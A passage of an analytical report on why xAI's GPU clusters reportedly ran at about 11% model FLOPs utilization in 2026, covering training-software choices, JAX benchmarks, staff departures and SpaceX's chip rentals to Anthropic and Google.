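| Avoid needless tensor parallelism | Move parameters between GPUs instead of intermediate results | 10% |

He argues against automatic differentiation on the grounds that it no longer does much. Specialists have already written the difficult parts of the backward pass, such as attention, by hand. The rest is mostly simple addition and the two matrix multiplications per layer. Once engineers write these out themselves, the program becomes a plain sequence of instructions that they can reorder.

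Breaking up modules depends on that freedom. The GPU should immediately do the multiplication whose result the preceding layer needs. The other multiplication gives the gradient of the layer's own parameters, which isn't needed until the end of the step, so the GPU can do it when it would otherwise sit idle during a transfer.

The reasoning behind the advice on tensor parallelism is similar. The parameters a GPU will need are known in advance, so the software can send them early, while the GPU is busy with something else. It can't do that with intermediate results, which don't exist until the GPUs have calculated them.

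Costello would also cut a long text into pieces and feed them through the pipeline one after another, which removes the need for a separate exchange between GPUs that hold different parts of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, he would spread the experts over all 72 GPUs in a rack. In his example, each GPU handles 128 tokens at a time and sends each expert about four of them. Pooling the tokens of 72 GPUs gives each expert 288 tokens, just above his minimum of 256.

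Costello's last trick changes how data moves between two pipeline stages. Standard software gathers a layer's full result on every GPU and then sends it to the next stage. Costello would send the separate pieces first and gather them on the other side, which reduces the traffic to an eighth. He calls this "8x faster", but that applies only to the transfer. If the transfer took up half of every step, the whole step would become about 1.8 times as fast.

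The gains in the table fall short of Musk's figure. If each one is an increase in speed, they multiply to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.1 ≈ 1.54, which would raise an MFU of 11% to about 17%. Costello may instead mean percentage points of the chip's peak speed, in which case they total 45 points, about the difference between the 40% he gives for other companies and the 80% he claims for Ceramic. That would take xAI from 11% to 56%, only a fivefold gain. If the stack could become ten times as fast, it must have had a much larger fault than any Costello lists.

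He also publishes no measurements of the individual steps. A company that uses JAX already has some of the benefits. For example, XLA fuses most operations automatically, and Lee and colleagues use hand-written attention routines where the compiler does badly.

### Does the programming language matter?

Python does very little of the computation in a JAX training run. Engineers use it to describe the calculation, and XLA compiles that description into a program for the chips. The matrix multiplications take the same time whatever language the engineers use, so much of the press coverage was misleading when it presented the change as a move from slow Python to fast C.

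Nvidia's record supports this objection. Nvidia set it with Megatron Core, which runs on PyTorch and which programmers also control from Python. Megatron Core's advantage over JAX comes from better scheduling, better use of the network and carefully tuned routines for individual operations.

C could still help reduce the overhead of starting tasks. Xhebraj and colleagues found that when they divided a pipeline into ever smaller tasks, the time needed to start each one eventually outweighed the benefit. A run on 220,000 chips has to divide its batch into very small pieces, so this overhead could matter more at xAI than in ordinary tests. A stack that fixes the whole schedule in advance could avoid much of it, but this benefit, too, comes mainly from the scheduling, and engineers could achieve it in other languages.

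Published results for JAX vary widely with the model and the chips. The table shows the speeds from Xhebraj and colleagues and from NVIDIA converted to percentages of the 16-bit peak. The other figures are the MFUs that Lee and colleagues report.

| Model and chips | JAX | Nvidia's own software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 256 H100s | 54% | 45% | Lee and colleagues |
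| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 512 H100s | 40% | 47% | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-3 size, 128 H100s, built-in pipeline | 32% | 51% | Xhebraj and colleagues |
| GPT-3 size, 128 H100s, JaxPP | 46% | 51% | Xhebraj and colleagues |
| GPT-3 size, 1,024 H100s, sharded data parallelism | 39% | – | Xhebraj and colleagues |
| Qwen3, mixture-of-experts, 30 billion parameters, 512 B200s | 19% | 20% | Lee and colleagues |
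| DeepSeek-V3, mixture-of-experts, 256 GB300s, July 2026 | 46% | 73% | NVIDIA |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 512 TPUs | 68% | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Apple model, 150 billion parameters, 32,768 TPUs | 38% | – | Lee and colleagues |

On H100s, JAX is usually somewhat slower than Nvidia's software and occasionally faster. Even JAX's built-in pipeline reached an MFU of 32%, almost three times xAI's reported 11%. If the 11% figure applies to xAI's Hopper chips, JAX alone is a poor explanation for it.

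The results for Blackwell chips are less conclusive. On the small Qwen3 model, JAX and Megatron-LM were almost equally slow, so the low MFU there is probably due more to the type of model than to the framework. On the much larger DeepSeek-V3, JAX was still well behind Megatron Core after six months of intensive work.

JAX does best on Google's TPUs, for which Google originally developed the compiler. The run on 32,768 TPUs shows that JAX can handle a very large cluster. Its drop from 40.6% on 8,192 chips to 37.6% came partly from a limit on the batch size, which Apple needed for the model to learn well. But TPUs have fast links across much larger groups of chips than Nvidia's racks do, and even Google had to build a separate system, Pathways, to extend training over slower networks. No public test shows how JAX performs on 100,000 GPUs, and xAI may be the only company that has found out.

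### What a rigid stack costs researchers

Costello warns that his advice is wrong for the average researcher, because it produces fragile code that is hard to change. Lee and colleagues at Apple write that they instead accept a lower speed on H100s in return for software that runs on several makers' chips and that researchers can easily modify.

Apple's engineers can replace the ordinary layers of a model with mixture-of-experts layers using about ten lines of code, and they have used the same lines in more than 1,000 experiments. They estimate that DeepSpeed, another well-known package, would need about 4,000 lines of changes across a typical collection of models. Apple has more than 10,000 experiments under development at any time. If a less flexible stack made each of them even slightly harder to set up, the researchers' time lost could outweigh the computing saved.

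Hand-written backward passes make this worse. Whenever researchers change how a model calculates its predictions, someone has to work out the new gradients and program them correctly. A mistake may not crash the run, but the model may learn a little less well than it should, which is hard to notice and even harder to trace.

A fixed arrangement of chips also needs a plan for failures. When a chip failed in Apple's run on 32,768 TPUs, the software replaced the affected group with a spare within four minutes. Restoring the saved state took another nine minutes, and the total loss, including repeated work, was 21 minutes. xAI's stack would need something similar, since a layout that required exactly 220,000 working GPUs would rarely have them all working at once.

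A company could avoid these problems by keeping a flexible stack for experiments and using the rigid one only for its largest runs. Its engineers would then have to rebuild each successful design in C and check that it still learned the same way. This would suit a company that trains one huge model at a time, but it suits xAI less well if Basenor is right that Colossus 2 was running seven training jobs at once in May, with models of different sizes.

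AI coding tools may have made a custom training stack more practical. If xAI did write much of its stack with Grok Build, as SemiAnalysis's post implies, adapting the stack to a new model or generation of chips could take days instead of months. The tools can also catch mistakes by comparing a hand-written gradient with one that JAX derives automatically, so xAI would have a reason to keep JAX even after it stopped using it for training.

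## The view that management and the pattern of use were at fault

A company with good chips and fast software can still get little training out of them if it leaves chips idle between jobs, gives them work that can't run fast, or lacks people who know how to set the work up well. Both the pattern of use and a loss of staff could have affected xAI in early 2026. These explanations are separate, because irregular use would lower average MFU even at a company with excellent engineers, while losing the best engineers could slow training even if every chip stayed occupied.

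### Pauses between jobs

The Information blames low utilization mainly on "bursty" research, in which a team runs a job and then stops to study the results. It adds that inference causes less trouble, because developers can run finished models on a steadier schedule.

Most of an AI company's research computing seems to be irregular. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Such work uses chips less efficiently because jobs fail, engineers stop to find mistakes, and chips sit idle between runs.

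There is no such breakdown for xAI, but a similar one could produce the reported figure. If final runs took 15% of the chips' time at an MFU of 35%, and everything else averaged 7%, the company's average would be 0.15 × 35 + 0.85 × 7 ≈ 11%.

Pauses lower the MFU only if the calculation includes idle chips. The next table shows how much of the time xAI's chips would have been busy if pauses alone had brought the average down to 11%.

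| MFU while a job is running | Share of time the chips are busy |
|---|---|
| 40%, the level most rivals struggle to exceed | 28% |
| 35%, DeepSeek-V3 by the simple formula | 31% |
| 21%, Beam's pre-training | 52% |
| 15%, ByteDance's test of Megatron-LM | 73% |

xAI's jobs more plausibly ran at about Beam's speed while half its capacity was idle, especially if xAI counted new chips that hadn't started work. If the jobs had run as fast as those of good competitors, the chips would have to have been idle for nearly three-quarters of the time, which is hard to believe of a company that was buying chips as fast as it could.

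Companies can also prevent much of this idleness by sharing chips. Suppose ten teams have 1,000 chips each and use them half the time, at random moments. On average, 5,000 of the 10,000 chips are idle. If the teams share 7,000 chips instead, the pool covers their combined demand about 95% of the time, and about 70% of it is busy. Inference for customers can fill some of the remaining gaps, but xAI had less of that work than its main rivals, since Grok had too few users to fill even Colossus 1. Long pauses at xAI would therefore point partly to how managers divided the chips and partly to a shortage of customers.

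Bursty use doesn't explain why xAI would do worse than its rivals, because they run the same kinds of experiments. OpenAI spent an even larger share of its research budget on these experiments than the two Chinese companies did. But the gap could be much smaller than it looks if the rivals' 40% describes single large runs, as the published figures do, and xAI's 11% is an average over all its chips.

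### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can lower the MFU even when no chip is idle, because the model writes many attempts at a task before each update. A chip that works on 256 attempts at once can use each parameter 256 times each time it reads it from memory, which meets Costello's rough minimum for efficiency. Once 224 of the attempts have finished, the chip still reads the same parameters but uses each one only 32 times, so it does about an eighth as much arithmetic in roughly the same time. Starting new attempts as others finish helps, but long attempts take up memory, which limits how many fit on a chip.

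The effect on a whole run can be large. Suppose the chips divided their time as in the example from *RollPacker*, with an MFU of 5% while writing, 30% while training and zero while grading. The average MFU would be 0.71 × 5% + 0.22 × 30% ≈ 10%.

Denain and Wu assumed similar values when they estimated the cost of published models from the arithmetic involved. They used an MFU of 15 to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they gave 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. With the appendix's range, a company that split its chips' time equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning would average between 8% and 22.5%.

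Denain and Wu assumed these values rather than measuring them, and chose them for H800s, which have slower links than the chips xAI used. However, they published them on 23 March 2026, two weeks before the news of the memo, so the 11% figure can't have influenced their choice. They evidently considered such low values realistic for reinforcement learning.

There is no public figure for how much of its computing xAI spent this way in March. The Information once cited a disclosure by xAI as further evidence that AI companies were relying more on post-training, the phase that includes reinforcement learning. That makes the explanation plausible for xAI, but it applies to its competitors too.

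### Seven models at once

On 8 April, the day Business Insider reported on the memo, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 had seven models in training, and added: "Some catching up to do." Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), an article on the website of a Tesla accessories shop, gives his list:

- Imagine V2, an image model
- two variants of a model with 1 trillion parameters
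- two variants with 1.5 trillion
- one model with 6 trillion
- one model with 10 trillion

xAI was already running several jobs side by side in the weeks that the 11% probably covers. On 17 March Musk said that three versions of Grok Build, the company's coding model, would be in training by the end of that week, according to Basenor's *xAI to Run Three Grok Models in Training at Once This Week* (2026).

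Running several jobs at once can waste computing power. Jobs that share a network can slow one another down. When a job on 30,000 chips ends and the next one needs 40,000, the free chips may sit idle until another job finishes. Each model needs its own settings, because a way of dividing a model among chips that works for 1 trillion parameters may work badly for 10 trillion. A team that could tune one run thoroughly may have little time to tune each of seven.

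On the other hand, splitting up a very large cluster can raise the MFU. If all 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 shared a batch of 40 million tokens, each would get about 180 tokens per step and would spend much of its time waiting for the exchange of gradients. If a job with the same batch size used a seventh of the chips, each would get about 1,270 tokens, which is above the threshold of about 850 that *How To Scale Your Model* gives for one of Google's chips. A failure would also stop only one of the seven jobs.

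In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who says he spent a year supporting the training of a massive model on a massive cluster at Microsoft, concludes that supercomputers and models of that size aren't worth the effort. He says OpenAI used the full capacity of a new supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, and the model "wasn't very good". So Musk's decision to train seven models may have been sensible, although the two largest would still have been enormous jobs.

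The seven models are therefore weak evidence that the chips were used badly. Hundreds of small experiments would better explain a low average, because engineers rarely tune an hour-long job, and starting it can take up a good part of that hour. Some of the seven jobs may also have started too late to affect a figure for March, since Epoch AI first counts half of Colossus 2's chips as running on 6 April, two days before Musk's post.

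### The report that staff reran finished tests

A more damaging claim is that employees repeated completed tests to make their chip use look better. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* attributes this to "some teams" in its last sentence. Because the rest of the summary is about xAI, readers will assume these teams are at xAI. Machine Heart, by contrast, attributes the practice to many AI labs.

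Both pages cite The Information, but its paragraphs on xAI's 11% don't mention reruns. At most, these sources provide a secondhand report that staff at some AI companies do this. They offer no good evidence that anyone did it at xAI.

Engineers may rerun tests because a team that leaves its chips idle may lose them to another team. They have more reason to do so if managers ask them to justify their chips. A rerun immediately raises occupancy. It also raises the company's average MFU, because MFU counts the arithmetic a model requires even if nobody needs the result. If xAI's staff did rerun tests, less than 11% of the chips' peak speed was going into work the company wanted.

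### Who left, and when

All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk in 2023 had left by the end of March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, describes the first six departures. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) adds that Tony Wu was responsible for the company's foundation models, the general models its products depend on. Futurism's *Back to One* covers Toby Pohlen's brief time in charge of Macrohard, and The Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders* covers the exits of Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang. The table's entries for the last two departures come from The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) and AI News' *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026).

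| Date | Founder | Work at xAI, or reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | **Oversaw infrastructure**; went to OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | – |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Left to start a venture capital firm |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Left for health reasons |
| 9 February 2026 | Tony Wu | **Led work on foundation models and reasoning** |
| 10 February 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety |
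| Late February 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Left 16 days after taking over Macrohard |
| By mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai | – |
| 12 March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Led the Imagine team |
| Late March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss | **Led pre-training** |
| 27 March 2026 | Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator", according to Business Insider |

The Information's organization chart of 7 May confirms that Musk was the only remaining founder. It also notes that xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April.

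The departures of some staff below the founders may have mattered just as much for xAI's computers. Uday Ruddarraju, who ran infrastructure engineering at xAI and X, went to OpenAI in July 2025. NDTV's *Elon, His Teams Are* credits him with an important role in building Colossus 1 and training Grok 3. Morris, in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*, writes that OpenAI made him its chief technology officer for computing after a year. Mike Dalton also left xAI for OpenAI in July 2025, according to NewsX. Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* reports that a third former xAI executive, Brent Mayo, now heads data center construction at OpenAI.

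### Layoffs and the rebuilding of xAI

Some founders left because Musk wanted them to. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Reuters, 13 March 2026) summarized a Financial Times article about a new round of job cuts. Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and they dismissed several employees whose work they considered poor. The Daily Star's summary of the same article adds that Musk blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties.

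According to Futurism, people inside xAI told the Financial Times that colleagues were quitting from burnout and that the constant turnover was destroying morale. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025) had described similar problems across Musk's companies the previous September, before the merger with SpaceX, and quoted one of his advisers on "how quickly he burns through deputies".

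Musk presented the changes as a fresh start. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around". *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk compared the rebuilding to an earlier process at Tesla. He had told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. He also apologized to talented applicants xAI had turned down, and said he and a colleague were reviewing the old applications.

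Musk did not mention the data centers or the training stack in his "not built right" post, which he wrote less than four weeks before the memo. The reports from that week are about people and the failing coding product. He may have known about the low MFU by then, but the post is not evidence that he did.

### Whether the departures slowed training

The effect of a resignation on training appears later, when a run develops a fault that only the former employee knew how to fix, or when new chips require changes to software that only a few people understood.

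The departures can't explain the original weaknesses of xAI's training stack. xAI announced the stack in 2023, when all the founders were still there, and some of those who later left had presumably helped design it. Kosic left before the first chips at Colossus 1 were running. Kroiss's exit became public on 25 March, near the end of the period the 11% figure probably covers, so it can't have affected the figure much.

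But the departures may have kept xAI from solving the problem. The company was moving to Blackwell chips in the winter of 2025–26, when JAX was still very slow on the newest of them. xAI therefore had a lot of software to adapt when Ruddarraju had already left and Wu was about to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, about a dozen senior engineers left before mid-March, in addition to the founders. If even two or three of those engineers had specialized in the training stack, the remaining team could have struggled to adapt it.

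Low MFU may also have been a reason for some of the departures. Slow training delays new models, and in February The Information linked the exits of Wu and Ba to Musk's dissatisfaction with progress on Grok. If some people lost their jobs because MFU was low, the departures and the 11% would coincide even if no departure had lowered the figure.

OpenAI has also had turnover among its senior infrastructure staff. Baxtel reports that it lost its head of data centers, its infrastructure chief and the leader of its Stargate data center venture in 2026. Nobody has published OpenAI's MFU from before and after these departures, and the people who left worked more on buildings and supply than on training software. Still, a company can evidently lose several senior infrastructure managers in a year and remain among the leaders.

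Management's priorities may have mattered more than the people it lost. At the February meeting where he reorganized xAI, Musk told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg. xAI did add chips quickly. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 1 had the computing power of 276,000 H100s in April, and the two sites together had the power of 832,000. At an MFU of 40%, Colossus 1 alone would have delivered the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s at full speed, more than the roughly 92,000 that both sites delivered at 11%. On these assumptions, xAI could have done more training with a third of the computing power if it had stopped building after Colossus 1 and spent the time on its software.

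This comparison is unfair to Musk in one respect, because better software can later speed up all of the chips, but only for a company that has already bought them. Having a large cluster early may be worth a few months of poor efficiency. Nicolls's memo suggests that by April xAI's own management thought the loss of efficiency was too great.

### The case for and against engineers from SpaceX

Much of raising MFU is ordinary engineering. Turning off the debugging option that slowed NVIDIA's robotics job and adjusting the alarms and checkpoints in Beam's training required little knowledge of how a model learns. Engineers who have kept Starlink's satellites and ground network running should be good at finding such faults. They also did not help build xAI's old stack, so they probably found it easier to call its performance embarrassing.

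Other ways of raising MFU are dangerous if someone looks only at speed. A larger batch can keep the chips busier while the model learns less from each token. Forcing a mixture-of-experts model to spread tokens evenly across its experts, as NVIDIA did in its speed tests, prevents delays but overrides the routing the model has learned. Arithmetic in 8 bits is faster than in 16, but its rounding errors can harm training if engineers use it in the wrong parts of the model. In each case the measured MFU rises immediately, but the damage may not appear until researchers test the model weeks later.

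Nicolls's appointments reduced this risk by putting a SpaceX engineer in charge of the computers and Devendra Chaplot, who came from the AI industry, in charge of pre-training. But Chaplot had joined xAI only in March, so he couldn't fully replace Kroiss's knowledge of its earlier runs. The arrangement would work well if the two teams decided together which speed gains were worth having, and badly if Nicolls judged the compute team by MFU alone.

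SpaceX later put its own people in charge of work further from their experience. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that an internal note on 8 June made Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, head of the team of several hundred experts who teach Grok subjects such as finance and science. The team supplies human data and doesn't run the training computers, so the change didn't directly affect MFU. Garabedian replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for only a year and a half.

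## Whether training improved after the memo, and what renting out the chips shows

No MFU figure for xAI from after the memo seems to be public. The two months ended in early June 2026, and the news reports about xAI from then until late November don't give a new number. SpaceX describes its computers to investors mainly by size, which doesn't show how fast the chips train a model. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 30 September lists future "nameplate compute" among the company's projections. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that computing capacity had reached 1.4 gigawatts by the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier.

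The indirect evidence suggests that xAI's MFU probably rose, but not by how much.

### From the memo to Grok 4.8

xAI's average MFU could have risen in May without any training run becoming faster. On 6 May xAI announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and rented chips presumably no longer count toward xAI's average. For example, if Colossus 1 had been running at an MFU of 5% and Colossus 2 at 14%, their average, weighted by Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power, would have been the reported 11%. xAI's average would then have risen to 14% once Anthropic took over Colossus 1. The 110,000 GB300s that had only started running in April would also have raised the average as xAI assigned them work.

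In its prospectus, published on 20 May, SpaceX said that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Eight days later Musk wrote that the new training stack in C, which he intended for Grok 5, was almost finished. Both statements can be true if Grok 5 began training on the old JAX stack or on an unfinished version of the new one. In either case, the C stack came too late to contribute much to the improvement that Nicolls had promised by early June.

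xAI may have become faster without it. Nvidia's engineers made JAX nearly ten times as fast on GB300s in the six months before July, and xAI was reportedly the largest user of JAX on Nvidia's chips. If it adopted even part of that work, its old stack ran considerably better in the summer than in March. This is the best reason to think that MFU rose, although it rests on Nvidia's tests with 256 GPUs and not on anything measured at xAI.

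xAI released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August, but Musk was still unhappy with the company's position. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarizes a report by The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, about a meeting around 15 August. SpaceX was just completing its purchase of the coding company Cursor, and Musk told Cursor's employees that xAI had "fallen behind".

On 10 November, according to International Business Times UK, he said the still unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by early February 2027.

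Grok 5 was apparently still not ready almost six months after SpaceX said it was in training. Slow computers could explain the delay, but xAI may also have made the model larger, restarted it on the new stack, or spent months on reinforcement learning.

### Why the models reveal little about MFU

The amount of training a model receives depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, the MFU and the training time. A company with a low MFU can compensate by using more chips or training for longer, and you can't tell from the finished model which it did.

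DeepSeek-V3, for example, was one of the best open models of its time, and DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s at an MFU of about 35%, which is equivalent to roughly 700 H100s at full speed. At 11%, xAI's two sites would have delivered the equivalent of about 92,000, or nearly 130 times as much, if all of the chips had been training. By this comparison, xAI wasn't short of computing power in April. Its rivals may have had even more, but some of xAI's lag probably came from its data, model designs or loss of staff.

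The version numbers are also weak evidence that training improved. xAI may have pre-trained Grok 4.5 and 4.6 before the memo and improved them afterwards with reinforcement learning. In that case, the models would reflect the MFU of the previous winter, or hardly depend on MFU at all.

Another weakness of Musk's comparison with Claude is that Anthropic was improving its models at the same time. If both companies had doubled their training, Grok could have become much better and still have been "not as good".

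A very strong Grok 5 wouldn't prove that MFU had risen, because Colossus 2 roughly doubled in computing power between April and November. xAI could also have raised its MFU and still trained less than before, because it was renting out chips. Without Colossus 1, it needed an MFU of about 16.5% at Colossus 2 to match what both sites together had done at 11% in April. It also rented out part of Colossus 2, so the required MFU was higher until new chips arrived.

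A better test would be how many tokens per second xAI processed when training a model of known size on a known number of chips. xAI doesn't appear to have disclosed these figures for any of the releases.

### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX disclosed the price of the Anthropic deal in its prospectus, two weeks after announcing the deal. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while it was taking over the chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. However, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus.

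But a week later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not promised Anthropic the site for several years. The lease was for 180 days, he said, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* also quotes him as saying, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". His reason was that SpaceX might want the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

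The two descriptions are compatible. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that SpaceX then amended the prospectus to say that either side could give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period", so the contract would last at least about 180 days. Campbell, in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, also writes that SpaceX was guaranteed 180 days of revenue, and adds that the prospectus should have mentioned this from the start. The contract ran until May 2029 unless either side ended it earlier, so it was worth between a little under $7.5 billion and nearly $45 billion.

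Virginia Business reports that Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs and the processors and memory they need.

Anthropic then enlarged its deal several times. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a 23 November New York Times report, gives the new terms from the prospectus Anthropic filed that month for its own share sale.

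| | Anthropic, original terms | Anthropic, after changes up to October | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full capacity due | After June 2026 | December 2026 | By the end of September 2026 |
| Latest end | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Early exit | After about six months | 90 days' notice, once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027 | At once, if SpaceX is more than a month late with the GPUs |
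| Most it could be worth | Nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |

The amounts in the last row are far from certain. SiliconANGLE reports $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter, less than a fifth of the roughly $75 billion that the original Anthropic deal and the Google deal could bring in. The lower figure probably leaves out the later years, when the customers can end the agreements.

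Google may also be paying less than the full fee. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month. The contract lets Google accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee, and $800 million would cover about 96,000. But the Times may have used an older or rounder number.

### Why xAI rented out its chips

Several press accounts treat the rentals as proof that xAI couldn't use its computers. The most direct evidence is Bloomberg's June report that the company had technical trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, is consistent with spare capacity. It calls the Anthropic deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure".

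According to IT之家's summary of the Times report, xAI used less than half of Colossus 1's computing capacity in 2025. Several executives suggested renting out the idle part to recover some of the cost, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026, the month of the memo.

If "used" means that the chips had a job, this is the first reported figure for xAI's occupancy. It would also explain much of the 11%, since jobs running at Beam's speed on about half of the chips would produce that average. But the figure covers one site in 2025, while the 11% probably covers both sites in March 2026. By then, Musk's engineers may have found more work for Colossus 1 or moved even more of its work elsewhere.

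xAI could also have left half of Colossus 1 idle because Grok had few customers, and trained quickly on the rest, so the "unused" capacity in the prospectus is better evidence of low occupancy than of slow training runs.

Colossus 1 could have been worth more to Anthropic than to xAI. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic planned to use the chips primarily to run inference for its subscribers. A finished model usually runs on a small group of chips, which can answer a customer without waiting for groups elsewhere in the building, so old network equipment and a mix of chip types matter much less than they do for one enormous training run. The site could therefore have run Claude well even if it was poorly suited to training Grok 5.

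The Next Web's article on Musk's posts gives a more favorable explanation: xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 and no longer needed Colossus 1. The prospectus supports this, since it places Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The Deep Dive describes the move as still happening in May, so xAI may not have finished it when it signed the lease.

The move can't explain all of the rentals, because SpaceX was renting out some of its newest chips as well as the ones it had left behind. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced that his company would also add GB200s at Colossus 2 during June, according to The Deep Dive. Because Anthropic had already taken the whole of Colossus 1, Google's 110,000 GPUs had to come from somewhere else, most likely Colossus 2.

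At the price Google agreed to pay per chip, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 chips. Together with Google's, that makes 480,000. Epoch AI's most recent counts for the two sites add up to about 670,000, so by this rough estimate tenants would have more than two-thirds of the chips. Anthropic may pay a different price, and SpaceX is still adding chips, so the true share could be well below that. SpaceX said in its May prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its tenants, as *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports, but that was before Google signed and before Anthropic's deal more than doubled.

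By the fall, renting out chips had become a business in its own right. In the SemiAnalysis article *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) write that the two contracts made SpaceX "the most profitable neocloud on earth" (a neocloud is a company that rents out AI chips). They report that SpaceX planned to build about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and they expect at least one future site to be for outside customers.

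SpaceX's accounts show that its AI revenue grew by 247% to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, with $1.6 billion of that coming from renting out chips. AI revenue had been about $0.7 billion a year earlier, so rentals made up nearly 90% of the increase but only about 63% of the quarter's total. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* says the AI money came "almost entirely" from renting, which is more accurate for the growth than for the total. Management expects rentals to remain the largest source of growth in the near term, according to S&P Global (2026).

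By late November, Udinmwen (2026) was reporting in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* that rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. IT之家 makes the weaker claim that the AI division as a whole brought in that share.

It's less likely that this business was the plan from the beginning. Musk had turned down the idea in 2025. Analysts who spoke to Fortune in May linked the Anthropic deal to the coming share sale, because it gave SpaceX a well-known AI customer to show investors. One of them estimated the deal would bring in $3 to $4 billion a year, well below the actual fee of $15 billion a year.

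Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX would recover the cost of its AI infrastructure in under a month, which is too optimistic. At the prices Patel and Nishball give for complete servers, the chips at Colossus 1 would have cost about $7.8 billion, more than six months of Anthropic's original fee. The disclosure Morningstar used may have left out the cost of the chips.

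Most likely, xAI had idle capacity at Colossus 1, moved its most important training elsewhere, accepted Anthropic's offer, and then found that tenants would pay more than Grok could earn. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Times that renting currently brings in far more than Grok does. That extra income would have been a reason to rent out chips even if xAI had been training at an MFU of 40%. The contracts are therefore weak evidence that its MFU was low, and no evidence about whether it later improved.

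### What a low MFU costs at rental prices

The Google contract is the most useful one for estimating the dollar value of wasted speed, because it sets a fee for a specific number of chips. Google's fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, or $11.50 an hour.

If xAI had kept those 110,000 GPUs and trained on them at an MFU of 11%, raising MFU to 40% would have let it do the same training with only 110,000 × 11 ÷ 40 = 30,250 GPUs. It could then have rented out the other 79,750 for 79,750 × $8,364 ≈ $667 million a month, or about $8 billion a year. The table shows the same calculation for smaller improvements.

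| MFU instead of 11% | GPUs needed for the same training | GPUs free to rent out | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 101,000 | 9,000 | $77 million |
| 21%, Beam's pre-training | 58,000 | 52,000 | $438 million |
| 40%, the level most rivals struggle to exceed | 30,000 | 80,000 | $667 million |

One percentage point would be worth $77 million a month on this group of chips alone, far more than a team of engineers would cost, even one that rewrote the whole training stack.

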